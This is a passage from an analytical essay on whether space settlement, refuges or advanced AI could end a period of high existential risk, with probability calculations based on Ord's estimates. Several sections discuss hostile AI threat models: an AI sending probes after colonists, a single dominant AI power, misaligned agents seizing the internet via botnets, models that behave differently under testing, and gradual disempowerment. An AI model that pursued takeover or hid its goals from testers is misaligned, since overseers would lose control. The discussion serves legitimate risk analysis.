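| Hostile AI | 1 in 10 | Probably little |

Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession, though a nearby supernova could harm the whole solar system. But natural causes make up very little of Ord's one-in-six total, so Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that space settlement solves the wrong problem. If later centuries carried the same risks and settlement removed the first three risks in the table, the total would fall only from 16.7 to about 16.5 percent.

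Pandemics are harder to classify. A spacecraft takes months to reach Mars, so most infections would become apparent on the way, and a settlement could refuse to let the ship land. This would work well against an accidental outbreak, but Thorstad doubts that it would stop people trying to kill everyone, since anyone able to design such a pathogen could probably also get it to another planet. Even if settlement eliminated the pandemic risk, Ord's total would still be about 13 percent.

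Most of the remaining risk comes from AI. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take control of Earth would fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that a hostile AI would need somebody to receive its messages, and that some settlers would leave Earth to escape its dangers and might cut off all contact. If there were many settlements, only a few would have to survive this way for humanity to have a long future.

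A commenter on Rendall's post answered that a hostile AI could send a probe, which is much easier than sending colonists. Current spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thinks an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, but it might want the same energy and materials as they do. Isolation seems useful against computer viruses and dangerous ideas, but much less useful against a machine that can travel.

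### What self-sufficiency requires

A settlement gives civilization a separate chance of surviving only if it can sustain itself without Earth. It has to produce its own food, air, power, medicines and spare parts, as well as the machines that make the parts. If it depends on Earth for computer chips, whatever ends chip production on Earth will eventually end the settlement too.

A colony might not need a complete industrial economy to protect against some disasters. As another commenter on Rendall's post pointed out, it would give some protection if it could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. Supplies for ten or twenty years might be enough for that.

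Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Mars colony would need at least a hundred years before it could feed a million people. Launch costs have fallen from $54,500 per kilogram on the space shuttle to about $2,700 on SpaceX's Falcon 9, and the company's target for its new rocket, Starship, is $10. If each of a million settlers needed ten tonnes of equipment, lifting it all into low Earth orbit would cost about $27 trillion at the Falcon 9 price and $100 billion at the Starship target. These figures exclude the cost of sending the equipment on to Mars.

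Starship first reached orbit in September 2026, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). Starship still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars (Andrew Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026).

KFYI's *NASA Reveals New Timeline For Artemis Moon Base Missions* (2026) reports that NASA has made Artemis III a test in low Earth orbit in 2027 and hopes to land astronauts on the Moon with Artemis IV in 2028. Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) adds that the agency's head acknowledged various challenges in meeting that date.

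Musk's plans go much further. In July he said he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that he called the number rather outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been there.

Water may limit a lunar city even if transport doesn't. *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years* (Rabie, 2026) describes a study which found that a city of over a million people would use up the Moon's estimated 600 million tonnes of ice in a little over two years, or nearly 800 litres per person per day. If that figure is for use before recycling, a city that recovered 99 percent of its water could live on the same ice for about two centuries. That would outlast most disasters on Earth, but it is too short to provide the lasting safety that the hypothesis requires.

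### How soon distance could help

Ćirković puts more weight on settling other stars. If nothing travels faster than light, people many light-years apart could have years to prepare for a danger spreading from another system, whereas a message from Mars reaches Earth in minutes.

Thorstad accepts that our distant descendants might gain this protection, but he expects it to take many millennia. The hypothesis requires the perilous period to be short. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has about a 1 in 800 chance of surviving 30 centuries. If risk then fell to 0.1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 0.13*v*, barely more than if risk stayed at 20 percent.

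Advanced AI might shorten the wait by designing ships and building settlements before any people arrived. Suppose the first ships leave a century from now at a tenth of the speed of light. They could reach stars 20 light-years away two centuries later, and self-sufficient societies might exist there a century after that. If the perilous period lasted four centuries instead of 30, the same cut in risk would be worth 10*v*, about 80 times as much.

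Fast expansion to other stars is the best case for thinking settlement could end the time of perils early, but it depends on AI, the technology that pessimists fear most. Settlers travelling to a star ten light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light would take a hundred years. If a hostile AI on Earth launched a probe at half the speed of light 50 years after they left, it would arrive 30 years before them. The head start protects them only if the danger never appears or can't travel much faster than they do. Fast expansion could still protect people from a pandemic or a war on Earth.

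### Whether settlement would add new dangers

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space could itself cause extinction. Independent worlds would have no common government and would be prone to total war, with Earth at a disadvantage. Settlers would also need to move asteroids, and could use that ability to turn them into "planetoid bombs" far more destructive than all nuclear weapons combined. As humanity split into several species, the inhabitants of different worlds would have less and less reason to spare one another.

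The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, makes a similar argument about the more distant future. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), Torres argues that colonizing the universe could raise the probability of annihilation, because worlds too far apart for any central authority to police would live in constant fear of each other.

Al Globus, an advocate of space settlement, answers Deudney in *Not so dark skies*, an article in The Space Review. He argues that asteroids make poor weapons and that anyone who wanted to attack a planet would do better with nuclear bombs. An attacker might have to wait centuries for a suitable asteroid to pass near the target, and would then have to change its orbit precisely, years in advance. A tracking system would probably detect the change in time, and making an asteroid miss Earth is much easier than making it hit.

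Gottlieb adds that bases around the solar system would help people deflect natural asteroids, and that this benefit might outweigh the added danger of attacks. This seems unlikely on Ord's figures, which put the natural risk from asteroids at about 1 in 1,000,000 this century. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal attack would be ten times as large. Globus's argument that attacks would be difficult is the stronger reply to the worry about attacks.

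Ćirković replies to Torres that distance favours the defender. An invading fleet would take decades or longer to arrive, the defenders could destroy whatever it came to steal, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. This argument works fairly well against wars of conquest between stars, but it doesn't answer Deudney, because the wars he describes would take place within the solar system over the next few centuries. Rendall notes that Deudney himself concedes that even energy weapons would lose their speed advantage in the outer solar system. Distance would not protect Mars and the Moon in this way.

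Without a common government, settlements would also find it harder to control dangerous inventions. Gottlieb reports an estimate, based on historical empires, that no government can function if messages take more than about three months to arrive. Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star, so the global policing that Bostrom thinks "black ball" inventions may require would be impossible between stars. If each of a thousand settlements had a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of creating something that destroyed them all, their shared risk would be about 1 percent per century and would grow with every new settlement.

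Globus complains that Deudney never quantifies the threats or compares them with a future without settlement, but Globus's own comparison contains no probabilities either. By Ord's estimates, the dangers that a Mars colony would clearly block add up to roughly 0.2 percentage points of risk per century. Settlement would therefore make humanity less safe overall if it raised the risk of a war that killed everybody on both planets by more than that. If the colony also halved the risk from pandemics, the risk of such a war would have to rise by more than about 1.9 points.

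Deudney wants humanity to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries. As *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* points out, Deudney says little about the coercion this would require. Kovic (2021) takes a middle position in *Risks of space colonization*, calling settlement humanity's best hope for long-term survival but urging people to start building institutions now to govern it.

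### Refuges on Earth

Refuges underground or on remote islands could provide some of the same protection. After an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, Earth would still have breathable air, plenty of water and normal gravity, so survivors would need far less equipment than on Mars. Ćirković agrees that refuges, food stocks and seed or DNA banks could help humanity survive longer on Earth, though he thinks people could do much of this more efficiently in space. That seems doubtful for now because, as he acknowledges, nobody has seriously colonized even Antarctica.

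Refuges also suit a short perilous period better, because people could build them within years. Suppose a network of refuges gave humanity an even chance of surviving and rebuilding after an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. On Ord's figures, the network would remove 1.7 percentage points of risk this century, a tenth of the total. A Mars colony that took a hundred years to become self-sufficient would not reduce this century's risk.

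A refuge on Earth only works against a pandemic if people are already inside when the outbreak begins, since a pathogen might spread for weeks before anyone noticed. Crews would have to live there in shifts, with a long quarantine before each change, for as long as the danger lasted. Because they would still be on Earth, a hostile AI or anyone determined to find them could easily reach them.

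## How advanced AI could end the period of high risk

Advanced AI might prevent catastrophes, perhaps within decades, whereas settlements and refuges would help some people outlive one. *High risk, low reward* mentions this possibility only in a footnote, because Thorstad thinks it raises too many difficult questions about AI to settle in one article. Its absence from the main text matters because none of the other mechanisms offers the prospect of such a short perilous period.

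AI could end the period of high risk by giving one power control over everyone else, producing better defences, helping rivals keep agreements, or preserving institutions for much longer than people can. These routes require different things to go right, and some need much less powerful AI than others.

### Meeting the risk from AI first

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom argues that if one is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face the risks of superintelligence. But people can influence the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Bostrom's example is advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive the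 risks of both technologies. If superintelligence comes first and turns out well, it could remove the danger from nanotechnology and many other dangers.

Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5 percent risk. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 14.5 percent. If superintelligence comes first and then makes nanotechnology safe, the total is 10 percent. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying to build it first raised its risk to 15 percent, that order would be more dangerous.

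Bostrom concluded in 2003 that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", although care and speed often conflict. He was less keen on speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book, Bostrom thinks staying in the present situation carries a low risk compared with the transition to AI, which is a big reason he finds rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable.

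Ord's estimates support the later view. The dangers other than AI add up to about 7 percent per century, so waiting ten years would add less than one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI from 10 percent to below about 9.3 percent. Waiting two centuries would add about 13.5 percentage points, more than the whole risk from AI. The argument about order is therefore a weak reason to hurry now, though it is a good reason not to postpone AI for centuries.

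### One dominant power

In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) uses "singleton" to mean a world with no independent rivals at the top level. A singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but it could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist. Superintelligence might create one, because the first such system could be strong enough to block any attempt to interfere with its goals. Bostrom lists weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power among the technologies a superintelligence might develop.

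For this route to bring lasting safety, one project must get far enough ahead that nobody can catch up or resist. How likely that is depends on how AI improves. If the second-best project is three months behind and capability doubles every four months, the leader stays about 1.7 times as capable as its rival, which is probably not enough to control the world.

If growth is hyperbolic, meaning that capability heads towards infinity at a fixed date, the same delay becomes decisive as that date approaches. The leader is only 1.2 times as capable as the follower eighteen months before the date, but four times as capable one month before it and 31 times as capable three days before it. No real process reaches infinity, but a short burst of such growth could turn a small lead into complete dominance.

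The dominant power must also want to prevent catastrophes and keep wanting to. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a friendly goal would not deliberately give it up, because that would make the goal less likely to be achieved. This reasoning applies to an AI with one clearly defined top goal. Amodei reports that present models are much more psychologically complex and inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. If later systems resemble them, something else will have to keep their goals stable.

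This could be the fastest route out of the period of high risk. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Taking control of the world's weapons and laboratories would probably take longer, but still much less than a century. The post-peril risk would then depend almost entirely on how often the dominant power made a fatal mistake. Who controlled that power would also matter, since a dictator could use the same lead to make a tyranny permanent.

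### Faster research on defences

AI could also make the world safer without concentrating power, by speeding up research on protection. Amodei suggests countering engineered pandemics with early detection, ultraviolet air disinfection, better protective equipment and vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly to a new virus. But he expects only limited results for now, because a virus spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organize quickly on a huge scale. Much of the damage therefore happens before they can respond. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders might keep up with attackers or even overtake them if they invest enough.

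War is a harder case. A shield that protected one country from nuclear retaliation would also make it safer for that country to attack first. Better defences would reduce this danger only if rivals acquired them at about the same time, or trusted one another enough not to exploit a temporary advantage.

Removing the best-known dangers would also not be enough. Without the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, Ord's estimates still leave an existential risk of about 4 percent per century, forty times the 0.1 percent that makes the time of perils hypothesis so important. Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters account for about 0.2 percentage points of this. Most of the rest comes from dangers that are unforeseen or that Ord doesn't estimate separately, so AI would have to find and counter threats that nobody has yet described.

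Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that new threats might eventually stop appearing at technological maturity, a hypothetical point at which people have invented all the major technologies. After that, no further invention could upset the balance between attack and defence. Forethought also suggests that space settlement might make defence permanently easier than attack, and that AI would make forecasts much more accurate.

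Technological maturity would make risk stable, but not necessarily low. If the technologies available at that point favoured attackers, the danger would be permanent. Maturity would therefore end the period of high risk only if defences eventually worked against every threat that could end humanity's future, and if humanity survived until then. AI might do the research for these defences within years, but installing air disinfection in most of the world's buildings, for example, would probably take decades.

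### Agreements that rivals can check

During the Cold War, neither superpower could be sure that the other would disarm. AI might reduce such uncertainty by inspecting sites, analysing data and enforcing agreed rules. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems whose goals reflect a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it, so that neither side would have to trust the other's future leaders.

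But each side would have to know that the shared system had the agreed goals and that the other side couldn't secretly change them. Current tests can't guarantee this. Amodei notes that AI models behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem that begins in training may not appear during testing. Inspectors would also need to find any secret project capable of building a rival system, which becomes harder as powerful AI becomes cheaper.

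Governments could begin with something narrower, such as restraint on biological weapons. Amodei doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI, but thinks this kind has some chance because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause in the most advanced AI development, so that society and safety research can catch up.

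A pause wouldn't end the time of perils, because the other dangers would continue and the transition to AI would still lie ahead. Its value would come from making that transition safer. A permanent enforcement system could end the time of perils, but only after governments had solved the verification problem and agreed on what to enforce, which could take from a few years to several decades.

### Institutions that AI preserves

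Safety would have to last almost 700 centuries to provide half the benefit of permanent safety, and no human institution has come close to lasting that long. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could make such lifespans possible. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that with AGI, an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

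The first step in the argument is that an institution could preserve its goals by storing a complete AI mind that understood them in great detail, then restarting the original copy whenever a difficult case arose. A written constitution can't show how its drafters would have handled a problem they never imagined. Storing many copies protects against damage. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Keeping the copies in different places prevents a local disaster from destroying them all.

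An AI that is copied faithfully can still change its goals as it learns. To limit this, the institution could regularly reset its systems, have less experienced versions supervise more experienced ones, and ask several copies to judge important decisions separately. These measures work well against random drift but less well against a flaw that every copy shares, because all the copies may make the same mistake.

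The paper also examines why past governments fell. Foreign powers invaded them, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, and soldiers joined rebellions. A world institution staffed by loyal AI systems would have no foreign rivals, no succession problem and no human soldiers who might change sides. It could use surveillance to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction. The short lives of past states therefore don't prove that later institutions must be equally fragile.

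All this depends on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough. The systems need only be about as capable as people, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive safety methods because it would have no competitors. They are especially confident that stability for millions of years on Earth is feasible, and think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible. They make no claim about whether anyone will build one or whether it would be good.

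They are confident about Earth partly because an institution that feared any shift in its values could stop change altogether, including technological progress and even philosophy. But this might prevent the growth that can make reducing risk a thousand times more valuable in the two-stage model. A society that became much richer before it stopped changing would keep part of that gain.

The change could happen in stages. An institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for centuries of stability. The paper adds that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. A catastrophe might come first, though. At the pessimist's hazard of 0.223 per century, humanity has a 31 percent chance of reaching lasting safety before a catastrophe if the process takes ten centuries on average, and a 90 percent chance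 if AI reduces that to fifty years.

### The effect on the value of reducing risk

If AI ends the danger within a century, then *N* is 1 in the two-stage model and the formula becomes very simple. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*fr*(*v* + *W*) = *fv* × *r*/*q*,

where *W* is the value of the safe future and *q* is the post-peril risk. For a cut of a tenth, this gives:

| Risk this century | *q* = 1% | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 0.01% |
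|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2*v* | 2*v* | 20*v* |
| 20% | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 50% | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |

The value now rises in direct proportion to *r*. Someone whose worries about AI lead them to raise their estimate of this century's risk from 20 to 40 percent should value the same relative cut twice as highly. Under constant risk, the change would have made no difference. If the danger lasts only twenty years, the formula still works as long as *r* is the risk over those twenty years.

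AI can end the period of high risk only if it ends the other dangers as well as its own. If humanity survives the arrival of AI but the other dangers still pose the 7 percent risk Ord estimates in every later century, the cut is worth only 0.3*v* when this century's risk is 20 percent.

The reasons for pessimism also matter. If AI is dangerous this century because people are rushing, slower development could make it safer, and *q* might still be low. But if it is dangerous because people can't reliably control minds more capable than their own, that problem may last as long as such minds exist. Since the value of reducing risk depends on *r*/*q*, a discovery that doubles both *r* and *q* leaves it unchanged.

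### Whether AI will improve fast enough

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputes the growth assumptions behind the most dramatic forecasts. The singularity hypothesis holds that AI able to improve itself will become smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that such rapid growth would continue long enough afterwards for the hypothesis to hold.

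One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent far more on research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Energy, factories and the size of atoms set further limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also tended to produce only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

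Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the rate of improvement as design effort divided by recalcitrance, which is the effort needed for each further gain. If effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant, linear when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, and can be hyperbolic when recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom argues for falling recalcitrance from the historical doubling of computing capacity, assuming that effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort spent on improving chips rose enormously, so the historical evidence suggests that recalcitrance rose.

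The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to Thorstad, who invited supporters of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one candidate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, up from a rate of every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had found that a newer model could handle tasks at least 240 times as long, taking a person 16 hours or more, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

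The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially, and it matters directly for automating research. But it isn't the same as intelligence, since a system that makes a tenth as many errors per hour might complete tasks ten times as long without being ten times as intelligent.

How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about a third faster. If AI did 99 percent, research would be a hundred times as fast. The bottlenecks Thorstad points to could therefore keep the acceleration modest, but AI is taking over some research tasks quickly. In one test, an AI has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had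 essentially mastered the test fifteen months later.

Choosing what to do next could remain a bottleneck for longer. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Better choices would reduce wasted computing power, but factories and power stations would still have to be built.

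Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics, three years after AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic. If models keep improving at that rate, their abilities could grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, at least for a while. Progress may be slower in biology or engineering because, unlike mathematics, those fields need laboratories or clinical trials.

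None of this proves that growth will continue until AI is thousands of times more intelligent than people. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Growth was accelerating when the model appeared, but it later slowed. Extrapolating from two years of rapid AI progress could be wrong in the same way.

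But most routes to safety don't need a singularity. Only the single-power route depends heavily on explosive growth, since it needs a lead that rivals can't close. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI of roughly human ability, and defensive research or treaty inspection could benefit from systems well below superintelligence. Thorstad's argument therefore makes it less likely that AI will transform the world within days, but doesn't rule out a transformation within decades. Rejecting the singularity also weakens one of the main arguments that AI will destroy humanity, so it lowers the estimated risk from AI as well as the chance that AI will suddenly make humanity safe.

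The recent results make it more likely that the transition to advanced AI will come soon. They are much weaker evidence that humanity will be safe afterwards, because the ability to prove theorems or run experiments can help attackers as well as defenders. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future in which AI improves itself at a pace limited only by computing power, and says that whether people could solve the alignment problem in that case is "something we are least certain about". Evidence that risk will be low after the time of perils would have to come from elsewhere, such as reliable ways to check an AI's goals or defences that hold up against AI-assisted attackers. If this century's risk is 20 percent, cutting it by a tenth is worth 2*v* if the later risk is 1 percent and 20*v* if it is 0.1 percent. We cannot work out which later risk to use from how well AI does research.

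## How advanced AI could keep risk high

Advanced AI could end the old dangers but leave people facing new ones. The effect on the time of perils hypothesis depends on how long the new dangers last. A permanent danger would raise the post-peril risk, *q*, while a long series of separate dangers would lengthen the perilous period, *N*. Either would make reducing risk now less valuable.

### A century of inventions in ten years

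In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years, because discoveries get harder to find and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches humans'. Slow experiments would hold back fields such as drug development, but even if they raised the required growth tenfold, AI would supply far more than enough.

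To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening in a decade. In this scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

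The danger of technology advancing ten times faster is that people would not think and act ten times faster too. If they did, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to technology advancing at its usual pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exponent *ζ*, which relates the hazard to the speed of progress, can represent this. Suppose a century of inventions would carry a 10 percent risk at the normal pace. Squeezing them into a decade leaves the risk at 10 percent if *ζ* is 1, but raises it to 28 percent if *ζ* is 1.5 and to 65 percent if *ζ* is 2.

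This is mainly a transition risk, and it ends when dangerous inventions stop arriving. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher "for many years", which could still be a small part of one century. But some inventions would leave a state risk behind. For example, factories run by robots could build far larger nuclear arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a full-scale war with today's weapons is unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but a war with arsenals orders of magnitude bigger would be much more likely to cause one. Those arsenals could remain long after the burst of invention ended, and would then raise *q*.

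### Cheaper means of mass harm

Bostrom's urn might contain a weapon that almost anyone could make. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls this a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) might quickly find recipes that people would otherwise take centuries to discover or never discover.

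Nielsen argues that the main danger is the power AI confers, whether or not the AI obeys its makers. The knowledge that leads to new medicines also leads to new weapons. One developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, criminals and open-source groups can build or adapt models that don't. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

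This is a state risk, since it lasts as long as many people have the means. If a million people could each end civilization, keeping the total risk below 0.1 percent per century would require each of them to have less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of doing so in a given year. With defences that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts, each person's yearly chance of making an attempt would still have to be below 1 in 100 million. Both requirements are extreme, so if a recipe for ruin exists and becomes widely available, *q* could hardly be low without the kind of policing that Bostrom describes.

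The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists. Some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and the cult killed dozens of people. Nielsen worries that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because the cult had willing people, money and scientific training but came nowhere near its goal. For such a group to succeed, AI would have to remove practical obstacles as well as gaps in knowledge.

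Nielsen concludes that much work on AI alignment is counterproductive, because well-behaved AI sells better and therefore arrives sooner. He may be right about the incentives, but in the two-stage model, alignment and protection against misuse each make the other more valuable. If AI ends the perilous period within a century, the value of cutting this century's risk is inversely proportional to the later risk, *q*. If misuse makes up most of *q*, halving the later risk from misuse can therefore nearly double the value of preventing an AI takeover now.

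### Rivals with powerful AI

Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, the owners could still fight each other. Nielsen expects several parties to build superintelligence unless one organization achieves totalitarian dominance, and he thinks we have hardly any of the institutions needed to manage their conflicts.

Rapid growth could make such conflicts more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Suppose one country's economy is half the size of another's. If they grow at 5 and 2 percent a year, the smaller one takes about 24 years to catch up. If AI and robots let the smaller economy double every nine months and the larger one every year, catching up takes three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a leading power expecting to be overtaken may feel pressure to attack while it still can. Three years also leaves little time to negotiate a treaty.

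Rivals may also hand more decisions to machines, because people would be too slow. Nielsen mentions the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system for automatically launching a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders were killed.

Each shift in power poses a transition risk, and the armed standoff that follows poses a state risk. The rivalry increases *N* if it eventually ends in a reliable agreement or one side's dominance, and raises *q* if it never ends. A standoff with a 0.05 percent chance of a fatal war each year would add almost 5 percentage points to the risk in every century, enough on its own to remove most of the value of surviving the arrival of AI.

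### Making every generation safe

Developers keep replacing their AI models, although estimates of AI risk often treat the arrival of superintelligence as one event. A safety method that works on one generation may fail on a more capable one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If AI systems design their own successors, people may understand less about each new generation.

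If building the first AI more capable than humans carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe and later models carry none, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving. If ten successive generations each carry a 10 percent risk, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With a post-peril risk of 0.1 percent per century, cutting the first generation's risk from 10 to 9 percent is worth 10*v* if only that generation is dangerous and 3.9*v* if nine equally dangerous ones follow.

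A safety method that also works on later generations is much more valuable. If it cuts each of the ten risks from 10 to 9 percent, the chance of survival rises from 35 to 39 percent, and the method is worth about 41*v*. Someone who expects repeated transitions therefore has a strong reason to prefer general methods, or lasting institutions for testing new models, over fixing the faults of one model.

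The figure of 35 percent comes from treating each generation's risk as independent. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that current methods don't work at all, and they otherwise work on every later generation, humanity's chance of getting through all ten is 90 percent. The truth is probably between these cases, because later generations will use many of the same methods but could also present new problems.

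These transition risks prolong the perilous period only while dangerous new generations of AI keep coming. The risks would end if AI reached a plateau, or if people learned to build systems that could reliably make safe successors. If neither ever happened, and each century brought one transition with a 10 percent risk, cutting the first transition's risk by a tenth would be worth only 0.1*v*.

### Losing influence gradually

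People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over society's main systems, without any AI being hostile.

Governments and businesses have practical reasons to respond to people because they need them as workers, soldiers and officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them, and that loyal AI systems could remove this dependence. If machines did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of capital and land. People might keep their votes and legal rights for a long time while having less and less power to defend them.

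People's gradual loss of influence to AI is best treated as a state risk, because it builds up while institutions depend on AI more than on people. It would tend to raise *q*, since the incentive to replace people continues after AI has become technically safe. It also fits the usual models badly. If people lost 2 percent of their remaining influence every year, they would have about 13 percent left after a century, although no single year would look like a catastrophe. A forecast that covers only sudden disasters would miss this loss.

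*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment or political conflict could provoke strict regulation or damage the economy that pays for AI. People might then recover their influence, although serious conflict would also be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can manage the risk, but only with considerable research, regulation and international coordination.

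### Attack and defence

Attackers and defenders will both use AI, so later risk depends partly on which side it helps more. This seems to differ between computer security and biology.

A defender who uses AI to find a software flaw before attackers do can usually fix it and send the fix to millions of computers over the internet, although attackers can still exploit every computer whose owner doesn't install it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could probably recover from that, so on its own it would not be an existential catastrophe.

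A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography, which keeps data secret, would be harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. If defenders were the first to discover that AI could break a method protecting much of the internet, they could keep the details to themselves while people switched to another method. Some replacements already exist, since the standards designed to resist quantum computers use different mathematics from older ones.

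Defenders would also gain from AI in that case, but only because researchers had already developed the replacement. Switching to it could still take years, and attackers with similar AI might find the same weakness before the switch was finished. An early warning would help much less if no replacement existed.

Biology is less favourable to defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, without very substantial preparation, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. Amodei writes that Anthropic has had concerning results from trials of how much its models help with biological work, and that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for weapons (reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Safeguards can therefore help, but only on the models that have them.

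Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous research before it caused an accident. Some researchers used to work on elements of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. As Nielsen recounts, many of them concluded that mirror bacteria might escape immune defences and cause mass extinctions, then published a warning and abandoned the work. Voluntary restraint is easier when only a few specialists could do the work. If AI lets thousands of laboratories do it, restraint by most of them will not be enough.

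### How developers managed the risk in 2026

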